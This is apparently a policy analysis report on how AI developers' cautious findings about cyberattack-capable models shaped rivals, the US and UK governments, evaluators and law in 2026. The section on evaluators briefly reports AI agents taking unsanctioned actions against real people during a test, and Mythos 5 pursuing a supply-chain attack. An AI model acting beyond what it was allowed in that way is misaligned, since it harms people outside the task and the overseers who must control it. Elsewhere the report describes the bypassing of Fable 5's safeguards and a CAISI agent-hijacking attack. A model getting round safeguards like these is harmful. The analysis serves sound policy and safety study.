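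Some of President Trump's allies blamed Anthropic for the alarm. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report published by AsiaOne, quotes the investor David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology and science advisers. Sacks complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April and in effect announced a cyber weapon. He said this "got everyone really worried", but conceded that there was some truth in it. The report also traces officials' growing concern to Anthropic's warning.

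The administration was divided about what to do. Trump was due to sign a broad executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower order on 2 June.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified testing process and a voluntary framework. The process would test how good AI models are at cyberattack, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer of such a model could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. Associated Press (2026)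 described the 30 days as coming before public release, but the order's text puts them before the release to trusted partners. The order also stated that nothing in this part authorised mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

This step was partly a cascade, since officials became concerned after a developer told them what its model could do and chose to withhold it. But officials also had evidence of their own, because Anthropic had let government organisations test Mythos Preview before the launch and OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. The new classified tests would in time have given them more, but the deadline for setting up those tests was 1 August, and the Commerce Department acted ten days after Trump signed the order.

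### The June directive

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone in less than three months from believing that no existing safeguards were sufficient to selling a public version, Fable 5. Anthropic attributed the change to better safeguards. It says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch. It also set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would slip through, and to pass blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Before the release, US officials, the UK institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these protections. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

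Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the directive an escalation in the US use of export controls on AI. The June order's ban on mandatory licensing did not prevent the directive, because the ban limited only what the order itself authorised.

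The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find some software flaws. This was much weaker evidence than Anthropic had in April, when it compared its new model with an older one and found an enormous difference. Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were few, minor and already known, and that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find them too. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

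But Amazon's report did contain evidence about the safeguards, and the April finding made that evidence look more serious. Anthropic had told the government that a model of this class was too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so the safeguards had to work to keep the public from its most dangerous abilities. Once officials believed Anthropic's warning, any gap in the safeguards alarmed them, even one that gave users nothing they could not already get from GPT-5.5. The April finding about one model therefore affected how the government treated its successor in June, although nobody had shown that the successor was dangerous in the form Anthropic was selling.

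### Objections and replies

On Sunday 14 June, a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. It had over 40 signatories that evening and 76 the next morning, by Cybersecurity Dive's count, and later passed 100. The signatories included the chief executive of the security firm Sophos and a security researcher at Nvidia.

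SC Media quotes the letter's central claim, that Anthropic's Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. This is convincing as a description of what Amazon had found, and it agrees with Anthropic's tests, but it is doubtful for the whole class of models. Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. In an interview for Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that Fable 5 could produce a proof of concept, which demonstrates that someone could exploit a flaw, but that only Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. The letter was therefore a much better argument for restoring Fable 5 than for treating Mythos 5 as an ordinary product.

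The signatories' other main complaint was that the directive hurt defenders more than attackers. Defenders obey the rules and lose the tool, while attackers can turn to open models from China, which Stamos thought were not far behind Fable 5 in analysing flaws. A proof of concept that helps an attacker get in also helps a security team understand what to fix. It is hard to say how much defenders lost. Fable 5's safeguards already blocked so much security work that, according to the letter, security specialists joked about them on launch day. The loss of Mythos 5 was probably worse for the few organisations that had it, because it could do work that other models could not. Many signatories sell or use AI security tools, so they had an interest in the outcome, although they know the field well.

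The government's public explanations were brief. Its letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, and at first the government offered only verbal evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared people could get around the guardrails, and quoted a Commerce spokesman on the need to keep America's lead in AI "while safeguarding our security".

One can still make a reasonable case for the directive. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 made the same model available, with filters, to hundreds of millions. A narrow bypass may be harmless, but someone who finds one may go on to find a wider one, and Anthropic expected people to discover universal jailbreaks eventually. If a hostile state discovered one first, withdrawing the model later would not undo the damage. Suspending access for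 a few weeks while experts looked at the problem did little harm by comparison.

This argument is too broad because it applies to every powerful model. Anthropic believes that no developer can make safeguards impossible to bypass, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would halt essentially all new releases. The directive was also a poor fit for the danger, since a ban on foreign nationals does not stop an American from using the bypass. The gap in Fable 5's filters also created no new risk from Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately left with fewer filters and gave only to vetted defenders. Perhaps the government chose export controls because it already had the power to impose them at once, while its voluntary framework was unfinished.

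Critics also objected that nobody knew the rules. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had co-written a bill to regulate AI, told the Associated Press that the administration was deciding company by company who could have the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* made a similar point. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a clear and fair procedure and a basis in technical facts. Without such a law, a company could not know in advance what evidence would lead to a ban or end it.

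### The request to OpenAI

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI was ready to release a new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, that it had shown the government its plans and, at the government's request, would start with a small group of trusted partners. The Next Web (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners and that the government had approved each one. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was participating, which leaves open whether officials could veto anyone.

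OpenAI's test results would not have required this limit. Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and built some components of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working exploit on its own, and OpenAI placed it below the Critical threshold. The company believed in broad access and planned a general release within weeks. It objected to the government's process as a long-term default, arguing that the process kept good tools from users and defenders, but said it was accepting the limit as the quickest route to a wider release.

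Part of OpenAI's explanation resembles a cautious finding. It acknowledged that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release and stronger safeguards. The two companies also had some test evidence in common. On one test of exploit-building, OpenAI's Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. On that measure, OpenAI had come close to Mythos Preview only 80 days after Anthropic withheld it, although Graham had said rivals would take at least six months to release something similar.

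OpenAI's statement that it was limiting the preview at the government's request is better evidence of its motive than its general remarks about uncertainty. A phased release could have taken many forms, and OpenAI disliked this one. The request was not legally binding, as far as OpenAI's account shows, but the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw two models, and any company in OpenAI's position would have taken that into account. OpenAI had also seen Anthropic's decision in April and kept releasing its main models to the public. So the June limit on Sol was much closer to obeying an order than to copying Anthropic, although Anthropic's decision contributed indirectly by changing what officials feared.

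### How the government eased the restrictions

The government began to ease its restrictions on the day of OpenAI's announcement, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It kept the ban on Fable 5. Restoring the stronger model first makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the technology, since they could examine a short list of American organisations but not Fable 5's many public users. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned to users around the world.

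Anthropic had made concessions by then. It had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. CyberScoop described the outcome as an agreement with the Commerce Department to deploy the models with new protections against jailbreaks. According to Fortune, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

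New evidence probably mattered less than these promises. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought so of the old ones, the tests gave little support for having suspended the model. Officials may have had other, secret reasons, but the new safeguard they helped develop targeted the bypass in Amazon's report, which suggests this was their main worry. The underlying model did have the ability officials feared, but on the public evidence, they were wrong to treat a small gap in its safeguards as a way to reach it.

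Anthropic blamed the confusion partly on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale with four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first criterion. The settlement still affects users, because the new classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one did.

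## Why do rival developers follow, and when do they loosen instead?

A company that sees a rival restrict a model may follow because it learned something from the rival's tests, or because it fears looking careless by comparison. It may instead loosen its own safeguards if it expects competitors to sell similar models without them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all written policies that take rivals' behaviour into account, and these terms can lead a company to either keep its safeguards or weaken them.

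### Reasons to follow

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI credits Meta with partly inspiring the five criteria it uses to decide which dangers to track. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold and any public evidence of how those companies safeguard those models. A rival's cautious finding can therefore count as evidence in OpenAI's decision.

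How much a company can learn this way depends on what its rivals publish, and they hold back some of the most useful material. Anthropic let METR share the main conclusions of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

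Companies also hear more about alarms that lead to a restriction than about alarms that don't. In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's safety staff warned Dario Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons, and he delayed the launch. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. The press covered the episode only months later. A rival that relies on public announcements will overestimate how often a closer look at the evidence leads to a restriction.

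Fear of blame probably matters too, though companies have little reason to admit it. If a model contributes to an attack after a rival has restricted a similar one, its developer can hardly argue that nobody foresaw the danger. Published promises add to the pressure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that Anthropic's old promise to pause made releasing a model without adequate protections more damaging to its reputation.

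Amodei gives more direct testimony about recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice because they want Anthropic to hire them, and other companies will then overestimate how much recruits care about it. Amodei also has an obvious interest in presenting Anthropic as influential.

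Developers may follow rivals for legal reasons. In a negligence case, a court may treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, so a developer that lacks a safeguard all its competitors have is in a weaker position. Voluntary frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, and a company that expects this has a reason to adopt the common practice early. However, the public evidence does not show that a fear of lawsuits motivated any of the decisions in 2025 and 2026.

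Copying also takes less work than inventing. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. But a written policy is much easier to copy than the protections it describes. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, has emphasised how much effort the ASL-3 protections took. A published safeguard saves rivals some of the design work, but they still have to build and run it.

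Vetted access lets a company sell a capability it will not sell to everyone, but waiting can reduce its revenue and its lead over competitors. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that by holding Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors, according to the same post. Amodei told Bloomberg that even the short delay to Sonnet 3.7 was "painful" because of market pressure.

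### Permission to loosen

In April 2025, OpenAI set out what it might do if a competitor took less care. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", the company wrote in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It would first have to meet four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that the risk landscape has changed in this way.
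2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
3. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The full framework adds that OpenAI will share information to support this claim.

The clause is based on marginal risk, the danger one company's model adds to what already exists. If anyone can get help with a weapon from a rival's unfiltered model, filters on OpenAI's model will still annoy honest biologists but will do much less to stop an attacker. OpenAI could therefore weaken its safeguards while still treating its model as dangerous.

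The requirements for proof and public notice make the clause hard to use quietly. The other two requirements are weaker than they look. As safeguards across the rest of the industry get worse, it becomes easier to argue that one more poorly protected model adds little risk. The promise to stay more protective than the rival also demands less when the rival's safeguards are weaker. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a competitor releases a similar model with safeguards that rate 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still keep that promise.

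Google has similar terms with fewer conditions. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, Google judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable partly by looking at other publicly available models. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, Google reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. Google can also accept its security against theft as adequate if that security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. These tests do not require Google to announce when a rival's weakness has affected its decision, or to remain more protective than the rival. Google says that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

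### Anthropic's policy from version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic had a clause like this before OpenAI did. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, it broadened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI published its clause six months later. It may have borrowed the idea, since it lists rivals' updated frameworks among the things it learned from, but it does not credit anyone for this clause.

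Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, made the dependence on competitors much more prominent. Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that safety was a collective action problem because, if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened.

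After the change, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, whatever its rivals do, for models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. The gap between the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry is much wider for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that the industry secure such models against the best-resourced states, but it does not promise that level of security itself. It promises ambitious security research, thorough logging of its AI development, and published risk reports.

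Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic might pause even when no written commitment required it to. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel weapons as the point where a model can replace scarce experts. Version 3.4, the July revision, narrowed the threshold for automated research. A model reaches it only if AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would be without AI and the overall pace of progress also speeds up.

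That threshold matters because two of the three commitments related to competitors that Anthropic makes in Appendix A apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach it. To reach the threshold, a model must be able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress must have roughly doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

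| Scenario | Evidence required | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
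| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, though not necessarily by delaying |

Neither promise to delay applies to a model that can help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack but cannot automate research. If a rival made a cautious finding about such a model, Appendix A would at most commit Anthropic to try to match a better safeguard. The appendix also leaves out the hardest case, in which both Anthropic and a reckless competitor have highly capable models. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but it does not promise to.

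If Anthropic believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly by pointing to competitors, it must publish a comparison with them and explain how that comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the trust must both approve. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not promise to stay more protective than the rival it cites, but its minimum protections against known biological and chemical weapons stay the same even if a competitor lowers its own.

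### How the same clauses can hold or fail

Suppose companies A and B sell similar models, and neither can rule out that its model is dangerous. Under their identical policies, each will keep strict safeguards while the other does, but may relax them if the other's are loose.

Strict safeguards cost a company $20 million a year in computing and lost business. If both companies are strict, attackers have nowhere easy to go, and each company gains $50 million from the reduced risk of a disaster. If only one is strict, attackers use the other model, so each gains just $5 million from the extra safety, and $15 million of business moves from the strict company to the loose one. The figures are invented, but they produce these annual results:

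| | B is strict | B is loose |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A gains $30m, B gains $30m | A loses $30m, B gains $20m |
| **A is loose** | A gains $20m, B loses $30m | Neither gains or loses |

If B is strict, A does better by being strict too, because it gains $30 million instead of $20 million. If B is loose, A does better by being loose, because it avoids losing $30 million. B faces the same choice. So once both companies are strict, or both are loose, neither has a reason to switch on its own, although both prefer the strict outcome. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will.

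In this example, if A thinks B is strict with probability *p*, it can expect 30*p* − 30(1 − *p*) from being strict and 20*p* from being loose, so being strict is better only when *p* is above 0.75. At 70%, A would relax its safeguards. B would then see a loose competitor and relax too, even if it had been strict all along, so a mistaken suspicion can lead both developers to loosen.

OpenAI's conditions would make that less likely. A company that must rigorously confirm its rival's behaviour cannot act on a suspicion. If each company also had to remain more protective than the other, neither could loosen first. A third, laxer company would have to start the slide, and both could then loosen their safeguards only until they were slightly more protective than that company, a limit that Google's terms don't set.

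The clauses work only while the advantage of cheating is small. If $30 million of business moved to the loose company instead of $15 million, A would gain $35 million by being loose while B was strict, and it would loosen even if it trusted B completely. The companies would then need a regulator or other outside enforcement to keep both strict.

### Did version 3.0 give others an excuse?

Williams and Freund were concerned that other companies would use version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy "as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adequate countermeasures". The previous version started from a high level of protection and allowed exceptions if rivals were lax. Version 3.0 starts lower, and Anthropic adopts stronger measures if others do or if it has a clear lead. Both versions depend on what competitors do, but the starting point matters in an assurance game because a company that waits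 for its rivals to become strict gives them no reason to go first.

Anthropic argues that a promise to act alone would not have achieved its purpose, because total risk depends on what every developer does. Williams and Freund largely accept this. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think it is better to admit a constraint than to retain a promise nobody will follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to make cautious findings, because declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. In return for the weaker promises, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and grades its own progress towards public safety goals, though it still chooses the goals itself.

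There is little evidence so far that the excuse has worked. OpenAI wrote its clause ten months before version 3.0. Google published its current terms two months after version 3.0, but it has its own arguments for them, and the timing alone does not show that it followed Anthropic. Williams and Freund also criticized Anthropic, arguing that if only collective action can solve the problem, the company should push harder for regulation.

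### The exchange of November and December 2026

Amodei did so on 30 November, in an essay that also announced that Anthropic would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called for laws that would require government or licensed testing and stop developers from training or releasing models past certain thresholds without matching safety improvements, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. He said no security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic did not cite any new finding of a dangerous ability.

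OpenAI responded within hours, though it had probably prepared its proposal earlier. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each limit. Altman and Brockman did not specify who would enforce the limits, and they did not match Anthropic's delay. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they pointed out that OpenAI had already paused some of its training, at a competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

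OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a way to set them. In November, Pachocki published figures showing how well successive OpenAI models predicted text after initial training but before the stage that teaches them to reason and carry out tasks. Researchers call the error in these predictions pretraining loss, and a lower loss means a better model. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

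On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called this "responding in kind" but argued that loss was a poor basis for a limit, because later training can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149). IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) explains that a limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that limiting it might push them to do more later training, which can teach models to chase scores.

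Each company copied the other's openness more readily than its restraint. OpenAI published sensitive figures and Anthropic followed within weeks, but neither adopted the other's main proposal. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share filing on 26 October, so the delay was not a reply to Pachocki. OpenAI's September pause came before the filing and could have influenced the delay, but Anthropic gave its own security as the reason.

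Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But index funds had to buy the stock at the close that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, so the rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution. It might still make a rival less afraid of announcing a delay.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could check much of what the other said. Outsiders never saw Anthropic's original training date, and OpenAI calculated its loss figures with its own internal code. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and external auditors based at the companies. Auditors could give each company more confidence that its rival was being careful, without either having to reveal its secrets to the other.

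## How does a developer's finding become an auditor's test or a legal duty?

An external evaluator can check a developer's cautious finding with new tests that might contradict it, which shows whether the developer was right. It can also test every later model for the same danger with the same tools, whichever company built it. One company's worry then becomes a routine test for the whole industry, and any flaw in the test affects every result. A law can turn common precautions into a legal duty if it judges one company's precautions by what other companies do. The rules in Europe, California and New York all allow this to some extent, but they let each company decide how much capability is too dangerous.

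### The UK institute's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks using cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model attempts an attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI had tested seven earlier models on its ranges before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so it did not design them to confirm Anthropic's warning.

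In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. This tested Anthropic's finding, but only on a small network with no active defences.

AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same range, where it also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks these skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, the similar results suggest a common cause. Although AISI used the same test on both companies' models, OpenAI did not adopt Anthropic's restriction and had released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how sceptics cited the models' similarity to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated. But similar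 scores cannot show whether Anthropic was too cautious or OpenAI was not cautious enough.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
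| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, the gap between 3 and 6 successes could easily be chance. The Zero Energy results are much clearer.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a route to the goal. The models started without login credentials, and their only objective was to recover the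 password hash of the research network's main administrator. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an attacker could use this one to take control.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The earlier GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. It succeeded in every run except one, which an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The five-hour figure in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) and other news reports refers to the fastest run. Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

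Several test conditions helped the models. A mistake in the router's settings let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking in. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The software also lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards.

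AISI nevertheless described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them. That is a reasonable description of what the models can do under these test conditions, but it would be misleading as an estimate of their chances against a well-defended company, where conditions would be harder. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

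### Did the tests confirm OpenAI's "Critical" rating?

According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, AISI considers the results evidence for OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack. AISI published the results on 1 December, three months after OpenAI declared the threshold met, so they cannot have prompted OpenAI's decision. But they make it less likely that the restrictions on Astra were based on a false alarm.

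The Zero Energy range fairly closely matches the part of OpenAI's Critical definition about novel attacks on hardened targets, because the models received only an objective and had to invent their own methods. But they began partly inside the network, and the target was a single simulation, so the range would not have established the rating by itself. OpenAI's own tests on a real browser and operating system provide evidence about a different part of the definition, and the two sets of results are more convincing together than either is alone.

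GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated below Critical, failed on the range, so AISI's results divided the three OpenAI models in the same way as the company's ratings. If Sol had succeeded or Astra had failed, the result would have cast doubt on OpenAI's judgement.

Irregular, a private evaluator, ran separate tests and also found a sharp improvement, though Astra still failed many of the challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39% on hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for Sol. On a set of simulated attacks that require planning and recovery from mistakes, the rate rose from 27% to 59%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

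### How evaluators carry a finding on

AISI now plans to run Zero Energy on models from companies other than OpenAI. It will first correct the router mistake, and it intends to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Reusing a test too quickly can spread its flaws to later results. If AISI had used the flawed range on models from five companies, it might have reported five similar results that all depended partly on the same unintended advantage.

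Carrying on also has clear benefits. An evaluator with standard tests can measure how close a developer's competitors are, which the developer rarely has a reason to do itself. In July 2026, AISI reported that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a restriction on who may use it is almost impossible to enforce. A company that withholds a model can use such a comparison to estimate how long defenders have before attackers can get something similar. Haigh used AISI's estimates this way to predict that open models would match Astra's cyber ability during 2027.

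Evaluators can also follow up concerns about how models behave. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack on a software supply chain. In September, AISI published a new evaluation of the same kind of behaviour in simulations, which found that GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. The order of events suggests that the incident with Anthropic's model led AISI to test OpenAI's, though AISI may already have been planning the evaluation.

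CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, does similar work under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the company's models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, as well as attempts to break into its products. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its staff at first thought that nobody could exploit them, but by combining them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, they could take over a user's session about half the time. CAISI also tests foreign models. In July 2026, it and AISI jointly found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

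### Where Europe's code turns practice into a yardstick

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Providers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show they meet those duties, though following it is not conclusive proof. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which include those able to help with weapons or large cyberattacks.

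The code's glossary defines "best practice" as whatever the providers of these models accept among themselves as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Neither definition sets a fixed standard, so as companies improve their methods, the standard rises for everyone who signed.

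The code applies the higher standard mainly to assessment. Signatories must have a state-of-the-art safety framework and keep it up to date. Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, and an appendix requires the same standard for elicitation. Suppose company A invents a much better test of whether a model can guide a beginner through laboratory work, and experts come to regard it as state of the art. Company B could no longer rely on an old multiple-choice test to meet Measure 3.2. It would have to adopt A's test or an equally good one, but not A's conclusion. If B's model performed badly on the test, B could release it without A's restrictions.

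One of the code's recitals, which explain its purpose, comes closer to requiring A's caution. It says that companies will often need to adopt at least the state of the art, unless they can "conclusively" rule out the risk with a less advanced method. An inconclusive result could therefore oblige a company to use stronger methods. A cautious finding follows similar logic, but a company could satisfy the recital with more testing and might never need to restrict the model.

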